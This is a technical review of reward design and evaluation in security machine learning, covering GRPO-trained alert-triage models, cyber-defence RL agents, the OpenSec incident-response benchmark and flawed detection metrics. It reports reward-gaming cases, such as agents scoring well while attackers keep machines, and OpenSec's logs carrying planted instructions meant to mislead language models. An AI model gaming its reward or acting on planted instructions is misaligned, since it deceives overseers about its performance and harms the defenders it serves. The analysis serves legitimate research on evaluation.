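The model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. Before any training on alerts, it closed 99% of the false positives but also 84% of the attack alerts. Canale recorded 1,208 alerts from ten simulated worlds, 57% of them on attacks. In one pass through the data, supervised training taught the model to reproduce the correct verdict and the numbers of the attack's own events. Reinforcement learning followed.

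To measure performance on new attacks, Canale repeated the training without the ten later types. Only four of those ten produce alerts that reach triage. The resulting test has 83 alerts on held-out types, 170 on familiar types and 159 false positives.

### How GRPO changes the model

The reinforcement-learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. For each alert, training goes through these steps:

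1. The current model writes eight answers, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward by checking it against the labels.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit known as clipping restrains how far one update can go.
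5. Optionally, training also applies a KL penalty.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that other triage studies use, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each answer with that prediction.

Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), who trained another triage model this way, note in *I²C-GRPO* that all advantages are zero when every answer in a group earns the same reward. The model then learns nothing from that alert. This happened with most groups in Canale's runs, because supervised training had already brought most rewards close to their maximum. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run changed the model.

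### When closing an alert pays

The verdict part of Canale's reward looks like this:

| | Close as benign | Send to review | Call malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on an attack | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| False positive | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |

An answer can also gain up to half a point for citing the attack's own events and lose up to a point for citing events that were not in the evidence. Canale's derivation omits these terms.

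Suppose that alerts of a certain appearance turn out to be attacks with probability p, and the model cannot tell them apart any further. Closing one earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

and sending it to review earns 0.5p. Closing pays more when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which means whenever p is below 0.4. A model that maximises this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

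By the same arithmetic, calling the alert malicious has an expected reward of 1.5p − 0.5, which is higher than the reward for review once p exceeds 0.5. Review is therefore the best answer only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5, a narrow range for an option meant for uncertain alerts.

Few defenders would draw the line there. If missing an attack costs k times as much as a wasted review, closing makes sense only when kp < 1 − p, or

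p < 1 / (1 + k)

Canale's reward implies a k of 1.5, because closing an attack instead of reviewing it loses 1.5 points, and closing a false positive instead of reviewing it gains 1 point. A defender for whom a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a wasted review should close an alert only if the probability that it is an attack is below 1/51, or about 0.02.

If 100 alerts each have a 10% chance of being an attack, Canale's reward gives 80 points for closing them all and 5 for reviewing them all. A defender who considers one missed attack as bad as 50 wasted reviews would expect closing them all to be as bad as 500 wasted reviews, while reviewing them all would waste 90.

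The gap also matters where attacks are rare. Roughly one in 10,000 of NCSA's alerts comes from a successful attack. If attacks account for that share of alerts, the evidence in an alert must be about 6,700 times more likely under an attack than otherwise to raise p to 0.4. A factor of about 200 is enough to raise p to 0.02. Under Canale's reward, every alert with evidence between those two strengths is worth closing.

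### Results on familiar and held-out attacks

Canale trained six GRPO models without the later attack types, all starting from the same one-epoch supervised model. Three used the reward above, one added a KL penalty, and two raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5. A separate model got a second supervised epoch instead of GRPO. The table shows the share of alerts each model closed.

| Model | False positives | Familiar attacks | Held-out attacks |
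|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised epoch | 89.3% | 10.6% | 36.1% |
| Two supervised epochs | 88.7% | 2.4% | 13.3% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 98.7% | 33.5% | 85.5% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 95.0% | 14.1% | 56.6% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 94.3% | 17.1% | 67.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 95.0% | 17.1% | 71.1% |
| Run 2 with five-fold penalty | 96.2% | 13.5% | 43.4% |
| Run 3 with five-fold penalty | 96.2% | 17.6% | 69.9% |

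All six GRPO models closed more false positives and more attacks of both kinds than the supervised model they started from. Run 1 closed 15 more false positives and 80 more attack alerts. A team that judged the models only by how many false positives they closed would have picked run 1, which kept the fewest attacks. The second supervised epoch closed 33 fewer attack alerts and left analysts one more false positive.

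The KL penalty made no visible difference. The only run with the penalty falls between runs 1 and 3, so it is weak evidence about whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

The held-out figures depend heavily on one attack, break-glass access without an incident, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts. The one-epoch model closed 25 of these, and the four GRPO models with the original verdict reward closed between 41 and 55. In run 2, the other three types contributed at most 6 closures, compared with 5 before GRPO, so nearly all of the increase came from break-glass. Run 1, however, closed at least 16 of the 27 alerts on the other types. Break-glass may have been so hard because the model's instructions list its use by on-call engineers as a common legitimate activity. With the attack removed from training, most of the break-glass examples the model saw were probably legitimate too.

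These are percentages of alerts, and an attack may have several, so coverage falls only when an attack loses its last alert. In a related test, a Google model closed 31 of 59 attack alerts, which left 17 of the 39 detected attacks without any alert.

### The opposite result with every type in training

When Canale included all 26 attack types in training, GRPO improved the model. It wrongly closed 15.6% of the 186 attack alerts in the test worlds, down from 26.9%, and still closed 96.9% of false positives, down slightly from 98.1%. This was one run, and only 18 of its groups changed the model.

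Before GRPO, the supervised model trained on all types closed attacks readily, while the one trained without the later types closed only 11% of the familiar ones. GRPO lowered the first model's rate to 16% and raised the second's to between 14% and 34%. Canale suggests that GRPO may move a model towards an operating point set by the reward, whether the model starts above or below it. On this account, attacks of unseen types are closed most often because the model gives them the lowest p. Canale presents this as a hypothesis that the runs do not prove.

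The counts in the table cast some doubt on this explanation. Run 1 closed 15 more false positives, which gained at most 22.5 points of verdict reward, even if the model had previously called all 15 malicious. It also closed 39 more familiar attacks, which lost at least 58.5 points. Run 3 also lost more than it gained, and run 2 roughly broke even. The second supervised epoch would have earned more on the same alerts, since it closed 14 fewer familiar attacks and only one fewer false positive. An incentive to close alerts below 0.4 can explain why the model moved towards closing, but not why it went past the point where closing raised the reward, at least on new alerts. Each run used so few groups that noisy updates or poor generalisation from the training alerts could have contributed.

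Chance in the GRPO step alone is unlikely to explain increases in all six runs. But the runs are not independent trials, because they share a starting model and the two with the larger penalty reuse the random seeds of runs 2 and 3.

### Why a larger penalty changed so little

If the incentive causes the closures, a larger penalty should reduce them. With a penalty of 5, closing is worthwhile only when p is below about 0.15. Yet held-out closures fell from 56.6% to 43.4% with one seed and rose from 67.5% to 69.9% with the other. Familiar closures barely changed.

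Canale traces part of this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose seven answers to an attack alert ask for review and one closes it, with a penalty of 1 for closing. The average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.53, so the closure's advantage is (−1 − 0.31) / 0.53, or −2.47. With a penalty of 5, the average is −0.19 and the standard deviation is 1.94, so the advantage is (−5 + 0.19) / 1.94, also −2.47. The larger penalty increases the standard deviation, so dividing by it cancels the penalty's effect on the advantage.

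This holds for any group with only two reward levels. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long reasoning tasks, derives the general formula. If a share s of a large group gets the higher reward, the advantages are

√((1 − s) / s) for the higher reward and −√(s / (1 − s)) for the lower

and the size of the gap between the two rewards appears in neither.

The penalty can therefore act only through groups with three or more reward levels, and even there its effect can be small. Suppose a group contains one "malicious" verdict, six requests for review and one closure. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 lowers the closure's advantage only from −2.36 to −2.47. The advantage of the correct "malicious" verdict changes most, falling from 1.07 to 0.57.

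The division also shifts the break-even point. Suppose the model either closes or reviews each alert in a set of lookalikes. For the same mix of answers, a false positive pushes the model towards closing exactly as hard as an attack pushes it away, whatever the point values, so the pushes balance when half the alerts are attacks. In this simplified case, GRPO favours closing when p is below 0.5 under either penalty, instead of below 0.4 or 0.15. A developer could therefore set the right penalty for a missed attack and still get a model whose choices don't reflect it.

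The effect also occurs outside security. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents received an extra reward for prediction during GRPO training. Changing that reward's weight over a tenfold range left the advantages about the same size, and training collapsed every time. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its comparison, training without the division by the standard deviation improved faster and reached a higher peak reward.

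### What would test the explanation

Canale proposes a test that changes which outcome earns more, instead of changing the size of the penalty for a closure. For example, the reward could be higher for reviewing a doubtful false positive than for closing it. That would reverse the sign of the advantages, which the division cannot undo. If wrongful closures then fell across several runs, the incentive would be a much better explanation.

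Another test would repeat the two penalties without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) distinguishes the three methods by how they treat the standard deviation, and Dr. GRPO only subtracts the average. In the example with seven reviews and one closure, the closure's advantage would then be −1.3 with the original penalty and −4.8 with the larger one, so the larger penalty would have a stronger effect on training.

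Such a test could also separate the effect of the incentive from that of the division in GRPO. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division biases models towards overconfident predictions when outcomes are uncertain, and that predictions stay calibrated without it. Its models predicted probabilities rather than choosing among three verdicts, but a similar bias could turn a slight leaning towards "benign" into a habit of closing alerts, even with well-chosen rewards.

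Both tests would be more informative if researchers could see p. Canale could not, because every fine-tuned model output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, the value in the supervised examples. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, calibrated on separate alerts. Researchers could then check directly whether the attacks that GRPO closed were those to which the model assigned a low probability.

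### Rewards in other triage studies

The most direct comparison of rewards comes from Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*. They trained a small PPO policy to contain or allow five-minute windows of network traffic, and changed only the reward. On simulated traffic containing network scans and floods, the four profiles gave these results:

| Reward profile | Recall | Precision |
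|---|---|---|
| A: missed attacks cost more than false alarms | 0.998 | 0.636 |
| B: false alarms cost more, with a large reward for correctly allowing traffic | 0.495 | 0.976 |
| C: intermediate penalties for both | 0.998 | 0.645 |
| D: similar to C, with random noise added to the reward | 0.696 | 0.926 |

Switching from A to B halved recall, as the break-even arithmetic would predict, because B raises the probability of attack at which containing a window becomes worthwhile. All four profiles cut the traffic passed on for further analysis by 63% to 65%, so no one could have told from that figure that one policy missed half the attacks.

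The pattern did not hold on Boss of the SOC, a public security dataset from which the researchers used about 12,000 records. Profile B had the highest recall of the four on this dataset, 0.873, and C had the lowest, 0.744. A reward's stated priorities therefore don't reliably predict what a trained policy will do on other data. Sahay and colleagues also compare the profiles by average decision cost, but they define cost as the negative of the reward. Because each profile is scored by its own reward, the comparison cannot show which would serve a given defender best.

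Some rewards penalise neither false positives nor missed attacks. Zloof and colleagues reward their model for asking about the findings that a panel of other language models ranked as most important, and add 0.2 points for asking any question at all. The reward does not depend on whether the final verdict is correct, but it still affects the balance of errors. On one set of denial-of-service alerts, removing the bonus for questions raised the false-positive rate from 3.15% to 10.08%, while recall rose only from 86.3% to 87.5%. Removing the reward for important findings but keeping the bonus was worse. Investigations grew from 3.7 to 4.5 steps on average, and F1 fell from 0.869 to 0.308.

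Zloof and colleagues also give some evidence that GRPO need not harm performance on unfamiliar attacks. They trained on one set of attack recordings from 2000 and tested on four sets from later benchmarks, including botnet and infiltration traffic. Their method had the highest average F1 on every set, though it still missed about a third of the infiltration alerts. They started from the same 4-billion-parameter model family as Canale and also sampled eight answers per prompt, so the reward is a plausible cause of the difference in results. But the two studies also used different data, gave the model different tools and counted errors differently.

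The reward can be simpler when a task has one correct answer. *Minerva* (2026) trains models to answer questions about threat intelligence, such as which known attack technique a report describes, and scores each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a near miss. This scheme would need changes for alert triage, where a missed attack and a false alarm have very different consequences.

Including coverage in the reward does not guarantee it either. Ghifiardi and Rachman gave coverage a weight of 0.6, and speed and false positives 0.2 each. They then ran a second stage of training with a reward aligned with their limit on benign escalations. The policy's 299 top-ranked groups of similar alerts, about 11,000 alerts in all, contained no false alarms, so it met that limit perfectly. But the test data held 37,205 real threats, so those groups could include at most 30% of them. Across all the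 alerts, the policy's ROC-AUC was 0.488, slightly worse than random ranking. Ghifiardi and Rachman consider ROC-AUC the wrong measure for a policy trained on a different objective, but the low score is still a warning for a defender who needs the remaining 70% of threats ranked above the false alarms.

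## Cyber-defence agents judged by something other than their reward

A triage model decides only what happens to an alert. In autonomous cyber defence, researchers train agents that also respond to attacks. These agents watch a network, judge which machines an attacker controls, and then clean a machine, block traffic or set a decoy. They usually learn by reinforcement learning in a simulator, because their mistakes during training could harm a working network.

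*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 25 specialists to describe the usual set-up. The simulator contains a network, an attacker with a fixed strategy and sometimes ordinary users. At each step the agent gets a partial view of the network, such as one bit per machine showing whether a compromise has been detected. A designer might set the reward at −2 when the attacker takes a machine, −1 when the agent restores one and +0.1 when it leaves the network alone.

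Studies in this field have generally measured an agent's performance by its average total reward. This is circular, because the total measures how well training worked on the reward the designer chose, not whether that reward was right. If the penalty for restoring a machine is too large, an agent that leaves attackers in place will score well in both training and evaluation. Totals from different rewards are also on different scales, so, like Sahay and colleagues' decision costs, they can't be used to tell which reward produces the better defender.

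### Counting compromises within a step

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) scored every agent on the number of machines the attacker held, regardless of the reward used to train it. This avoided the circularity of judging an agent by its own training reward.

The experiments used two simulators. Yawning Titan represents a network as a graph, in this case a line of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed machine and spreads. It attacks on 90% of steps, always successfully, and does nothing on the other 10%. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine, and in an extended version it can also place a decoy. CAGE 2 is closer to an office network, with 13 machines in three subnets and 145 possible defensive actions. Its attacker has partial information about the layout and takes the shortest route to an important operational server.

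In both simulators, attacker and defender take turns within a time step, and the simulator calculates the reward at the end. Anything that the defender undoes before then leaves no trace in the reward. In Bates and colleagues' example, the attacker held three machines partway through a step but only two at the end. A reward of −1 per compromised machine would be −2, the same as if the third machine had stayed safe. Their ground-truth score takes the larger count:

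score(t) = max(machines held during step t, machines held at its end)

Here that is max(3, 2), or 3. Lower scores are better.

An agent's reward can differ greatly from its ground-truth score. When the attacker moves first in Yawning Titan, the best a defender can do is restore the entry machine straight after each attack. Agents that earned a point for every step ending with a clean network learned to do this and earned all 100 possible points. Their ground-truth score was 0.9 because the attacker had got into a machine on nine steps out of ten. A real intruder might need only that brief access to steal a password.

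### Five rewards compared

Bates and colleagues trained agents with five rewards in Yawning Titan and four in CAGE 2. They repeated each training 25 times and tested every resulting agent on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives average ground-truth scores for agents trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan column averages over all network sizes and turn orders, with decoys available.

| Reward | What it pays in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan score | CAGE 2 score |
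|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if the attacker holds no machine, −1 if it holds all | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no machine | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per machine held, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| Dense negative | −1 per machine held | 6.29 | not tested |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every machine | 10.29 | 2.77 |

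A sparse reward gives an agent feedback in only a few situations, while a dense reward does so in many. In CAGE 2, the sparse negative reward penalises only successful attacks on the operational server, and the complex dense reward is the simulator's default.

Rewards given for a clean network did best in both simulators. With 50 machines in Yawning Titan, the average score (lower is better) was 6.58 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 16.06 for the complex dense one. The same two clean-network rewards did best when agents were trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm, and the sparse negative reward did worst. The gaps in CAGE 2 are much smaller. The 95% confidence intervals for the sparse positive and default rewards, 1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51, overlap slightly.

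Making a reward sparse is not enough to fix the problem, since the worst reward is also sparse. The sparse negative reward in Yawning Titan stays at its maximum as long as one machine is clean, so it gives an agent no reason to protect a second machine. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward averaged a perfect score of 0.0 while the attacker held an average of 9.3 machines. In the 50-machine network, the attacker held an average of 22.8.

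In CAGE 2 the same kind of reward failed differently. Agents that lost points only for attacks on the operational server suffered more of those attacks than any other agents, 4.93 per episode compared with 0.03 under the default reward. They did badly on the target itself, so they weren't exploiting a badly chosen one. Bates and colleagues note that, in general, an agent rewarded only through penalties for bad outcomes has less to learn from as it improves, because those outcomes become rare. The sparse positive reward works better partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent receives the reward early and often.

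### What the ranking measures

A poor ground-truth score can therefore mean that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or that training failed to produce the behaviour it favours. Training seems to have failed with the dense negative reward in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moves first, an agent can earn this reward's maximum of zero by restoring the entry machine after every attack. In the 50-machine network with decoys, none of the 25 agents trained on this reward learned to do so, but all 25 trained on the sparse positive reward did.

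Performance also depended heavily on training. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but in Bates and colleagues' first attempts it changed the results considerably. They traced this to the standard PPO software, which applies one shared limit to two kinds of update. After they separated the two and tuned some settings, the sparse positive reward produced the best possible defender in all 25 runs of one ten-machine test, up from 10. In another test, with decoys and a random turn order, its average score worsened from 0.99 to 2.69. The main comparison used mostly default settings, so better tuning might narrow some gaps. The sign of the reward doesn't seem to explain the differences between rewards, because a version that gave 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise did about as well as the original in most tests.

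The sparse rewards also lost in one setting. When the defender moved first in a 50-machine network without decoys, the dense negative reward scored 8.30 and the sparse positive one 12.68. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain why in *Less is more?*, an earlier and smaller version of the study. The attacker moves last, so a step can end with a clean network only if the attacker does nothing, which happens on 10% of steps. The agent therefore rarely receives the reward it needs to learn from.

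In CAGE 2 the choice of yardstick decides the winner. The default reward takes off 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server, 1 for each step it holds an office ("enterprise") server and 0.1 for each step it holds a user's machine. Restoring a machine costs 1 point, as much as leaving a user's machine in enemy hands for ten steps. Agents trained on this reward accordingly spent most of their restores on office servers. Here is how they compare with agents trained on the sparse positive reward:

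| Measure in CAGE 2 | Default reward | Sparse positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth score (lower is better) | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Ground-truth score in the worst 5% of cases | 2.02 | 3.11 |
| Average default reward per step (higher is better) | −0.99 | −1.37 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Privileged access to office servers, count per episode | 21.80 | 1.31 |
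| Restores per episode | 85.6 | 66.3 |

Agents trained on the default reward score best on that reward but hold fewer machines than the sparse positive agents. Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse positive agents, which kept the attacker mostly on users' machines, and they consider it untenable to leave an attacker next to the target server. An operator whose factory stops when that server fails might still choose the default agents.

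So the ground-truth score is a proxy too, despite its name. It treats a laptop and a critical server alike and ignores any harm done by the agent's responses. The sparse positive agents that did so well when the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan restored a machine on every one of the 100 steps, which would be intolerable if people were using those machines. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend a network by disrupting normal traffic. Calculating the score also requires knowing every machine the attacker holds, so it can be used to detect a bad reward in a simulator but not to monitor an agent on a live network. It is still clearly better than the training reward, because researchers can use it to compare agents with different rewards, and it does not change when a designer adjusts a penalty.

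### Mis-specified tasks in 66 papers

A better evaluation measure cannot fix an agent whose simulated task is wrong. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, 15 of them on intrusion detection. They selected papers that were from leading venues or had many citations. Two reviewers checked each paper for eleven pitfalls and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

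They judged the task clearly mis-specified in 17 papers (25.8%) and partly so in another 6 (9.1%). Their example is a network-defence agent whose reward leads it to lock every account, which would earn an excellent score but have no practical value. In half the papers, the evaluation did not fully show that the gains came from what the agent had learned rather than from extra information or powerful actions built into the task. Two thirds did too little to measure how results vary between training runs, so a reported score may come from one lucky run.

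A common modelling error is to present unrelated samples to the agent as a sequence. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to raise the sum of present and future rewards,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This makes sense when an action changes what happens next, as isolating a machine does. But suppose an agent labels a file of recorded connections one after another. Its verdict on the first connection affects r₁ and nothing else, because the next connection in the file is the same whatever it decides. With γ at 0.99 and a long file, the later rewards together have 99 times the weight of r₁. If the agent happens to call a connection benign just before a run of easy cases, training credits the verdict with the easy points that follow. With enough randomly ordered data, this undeserved credit averages out. With a fixed recording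 it may not, and the agent can learn patterns in the order of the file that have nothing to do with attacks.

A detector can still use context. As El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out, evidence for an attack may be spread over many flows, and a detector can receive those flows together as one input. The error is treating a verdict as if it caused the next sample.

The remedy is to make each sample its own episode, so that G equals r₁. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley et al., 2025) tested this on Android malware. In the chained version, an episode ended as soon as the agent misclassified a malicious app, so a miss also forfeited any reward from the remaining samples. The size of that penalty depended on how much data was left. One-sample episodes did better in 74 of 100 settings, by an average of 2.31 points of time-averaged F1. They did worse in three of the four settings where the detector had neither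 monthly retraining nor the option of setting uncertain apps aside. The two versions also used different reward values, so episode length may not explain the whole difference. The theoretical argument against chaining is stronger than this experimental evidence.

A simulator's turn order can also create false regularities, so a high score may depend on a timing convention that no real attacker follows. In the review's own experiments with CAGE 2, where a perfect score is 0, agents trained with the defender moving first scored −17.2 when tested that way and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained against the direct attacker scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against one that wanders through the whole network. These scores are training rewards, with the weaknesses described above, but they allow a fair comparison of the same agents under different conditions.

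### OpenSec and the missing penalty

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) studies language models as incident responders and reports their rewards alongside separate measures of what they did. Each episode is a simulated incident of up to 15 steps. The attacker starts with a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reaches data and tries to take it out of the network. The model reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain instructions planted to mislead it. It can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report.

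The reward has four parts:

- The model gains 1 point for each correct field in the report and loses half a point for each field it leaves unknown.
- It gains 1 point for each correct containment and loses half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap for each category.
- It loses 2 points each time it acts on planted instructions.
- It loses 0.1 points per step.

The reward includes no penalty for failing to contain the attack. Barnes omitted it deliberately, to teach models to choose the right action before teaching them not to miss one. Models still have some reason to act, because a correct containment earns a point. But that point is worth no more than one correct field in the report, however much data the attacker takes, so a model can earn a respectable reward by accurately describing an attack that it allowed to continue.

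The reward is also lenient towards wrong actions. If a containment has probability p of being right, it earns on average

p − 0.5(1 − p)

before the small charge for the step. This is positive whenever p exceeds one third. Once wrong actions reach the cap, more of the same kind cost nothing except the step.

Barnes ran four models on 40 incidents each:

| Model | Average reward | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Step of first containment |
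|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Barnes calls the fourth column a false-positive rate, but it counts incidents, not benign events. The two models with the highest rewards took wrong actions in the most incidents. Each of the four models made between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong containments for every correct one. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, so the mistakes cancel less than a quarter of the points earned from correct containments.

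Barnes attributes the results mainly to a lack of restraint, since all the models identified the real threat when they acted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest incidents with a wrong containment, but it contained nothing in 15 of the 40. Whether it was the best or the worst defender depends on how harmful an interrupted service is compared with an unchecked attack, which the reward does not establish. With only 40 incidents per model, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

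In a small preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward. The model was from the same family as Canale's, and the training used a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of the reward separately. The trained model acted in 75% of incidents, took a wrong action in 70% and a correct one in 47.5%. It submitted a report in only 25%. Barnes does not give the model's results before training, so it isn't clear which of these faults the training caused.

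### A limit on benign escalations

A designer can also separate a defender's requirement from the reward by making it a limit. If the reward only penalises false alarms, the agent can accept more of them to gain points elsewhere. A limit on false alarms rules out any policy that exceeds it, however high its reward.

Ghifiardi and Rachman set such a limit in their comparison of alert-triage methods on 74,909 alerts from a telecommunications company. With TP and FP counting the real threats and benign alerts that a method escalates, the rule is

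FP / (FP + TP) ≤ κ

where κ is 0.10 in the strictest setting and 0.50 in the loosest. The left side, the benign share of escalated alerts, is 1 minus precision and not the false-positive rate. The limit directly controls how much of the analysts' time goes to waste.

An isolation forest, one of the anomaly detectors, met the strictest limit while catching very few threats. It scores an alert by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. Its 50 top-ranked alerts were all real threats, but they made up only 0.1% of the threats in the test. Its top 1,000 included almost no benign alerts and covered 2.7% of the threats. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend escalating more alerts when missing a threat is far worse than reviewing a benign alert, but the limit does not require this.

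Whether a method meets the limit can also depend on whether it ranks single alerts or groups of similar ones. The reinforcement-learning policy's benign share of 0.000 came from ranking groups. When Ghifiardi and Rachman ranked single alerts, 50.3% of the policy's top 10,487 were benign, which fails even the loosest limit. They regard the group result as the valid one because the alerts have only 503 distinct feature patterns, so ties make a ranking of single alerts partly arbitrary.

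Their own study with four analysts casts doubt on that choice. For one deck, they drew 3,027 alerts from the policy's top 32 groups, and only 43.3% were threats, which is hard to reconcile with a benign share of 0.000 for the same groups. Analysts have to read individual alerts, so the perfect group score is a poor guide to how much time the policy would save them.

Ghifiardi and Rachman present the small overlap between the methods' choices as insurance against any one method's blind spots. Its value depends on the quality of the alerts that each method adds. Of the 8,456 alerts that only the isolation forest selected, 94.9% were threats. Of the 6,774 that only the reinforcement-learning policy selected, 28.6% were threats, which is worse than random selection would have done, since threats made up 50.3% of the test as a whole.

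The labels in this comparison are analysts' verdicts, which may not be fully independent of the detectors' inputs. One input, the category that the company's monitoring system assigns to an alert, separated threats from benign alerts with a ROC-AUC of 0.995. Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that past verdicts may have shaped the rules that assign these categories, and they recommend an audit before deployment. If the verdicts and categories share mistakes, a detector's output can match both and still miss attacks that analysts have been dismissing as benign.

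## Scoring rules that a detector without skill can win

Even with correct labels, some scoring rules give high scores to a detector that has learned nothing. A simple check is to score one detector that never raises an alert, one that flags everything and one that flags events at random. Several popular rules give at least one of these detectors a high score.

### Accuracy and recall on their own

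Accuracy is the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly. On the example network with 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them from attacks, a detector that never raises an alert has an accuracy of 99.998%. The detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has an accuracy of only 99.9%, because it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Since each true alert adds one correct classification and each false alert removes one, a detector is more accurate than one that never raises an alert only if more than half of its alerts are real.

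Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, advise against using accuracy to evaluate anomaly detection for this reason. Yet *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) lists accuracy and F1 as the most common measures in its field. Attacks make up 1.04% of the records in WADI, a water-distribution dataset that the survey covers, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 98.96% accurate on it.

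Recall has the opposite weakness, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1. In Canale's simulation, the signatures found 73% of attacks without an alert budget and raised about one false positive for every 90 events. If one alert is enough to count an attack as found, a detector that flagged one event in 90 at random would find 67% of 100-event attacks. The signatures may well have had more skill than that, but recall alone isn't enough to tell.

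The signatures found 1% of attacks within a budget of 100 false positives a day, which was about 2% of the false positives they raised. This suggests that their scores did little to rank real attacks above false alarms. Canale's tuned method that follows links between people, machines and services found 65% of attacks within a budget of one false positive a day.

A detector can also get perfect precision by flagging only the most obvious attack. Fixing the number of alerts at k prevents both tricks. Sørbø and Ruocco point out that recall among the k highest-scored points then equals precision among them multiplied by k and divided by the number of attack points. Since k and the number of attack points are the same for every detector, the two measures rank detectors identically.

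### Point adjustment

Intrusion detectors for factories and utilities often read physical measurements, such as water levels and valve positions, instead of network connections. SWaT, a widely used dataset from a research water-treatment plant, has one record a second, or about 950,000 over 11 days. A ten-minute attack therefore appears as 600 consecutive attack points. A detector that flags only a few of them has low recall, even though one alarm could be enough to send an operator to investigate.

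Point adjustment, introduced in 2018, counts every point of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. It leaves the detector's verdicts on benign points unchanged.

Take 1,000 points that include one attack of 100 points, and a detector that flags 5% of all points at random. It flags about 5 attack points and 45 benign ones, which gives a precision of 0.10, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.07. The chance that it flags at least one attack point is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Point adjustment then credits it with all 100, so recall rises to 1, precision to 100/145 and F1 to 0.82. Here is how it compares with two detectors that have some skill:

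| Detector | Attack points flagged | Benign points flagged | F1 | Point-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 45 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Skilled but noisy | 60 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Late, with no false alarms | 20 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The adjustment scores the late detector sensibly, but it ranks the random one above the noisy one. One lucky flag inside the attack counts as 100 true positives, while a flag outside it counts as only one false positive. Once a detector has hit the attack, only its false alarms affect the score, which favours detectors that guess rarely.

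A lucky guess becomes more likely as the attack grows longer, as Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) warn in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*. If one attack covers 1,000 of 10,000 points, a detector that flags 0.5% of points at random hits the attack 99% of the time, and its adjusted F1 is then 0.98.

Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed how much this mattered in practice. Random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, as good as the best published detectors. Without the adjustment, they reached 0.216 and 0.109. Even those figures are not zero, because F1 has a floor of its own. If attacks make up a share π of the points, flagging everything gives an F1 of

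2π / (1 + π)

Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.216 when the share of attacks, π, is about 12%, and 0.67 when the test is balanced. An F1 that would be impressive when attacks are rare can therefore be worse than flagging everything on a balanced test.

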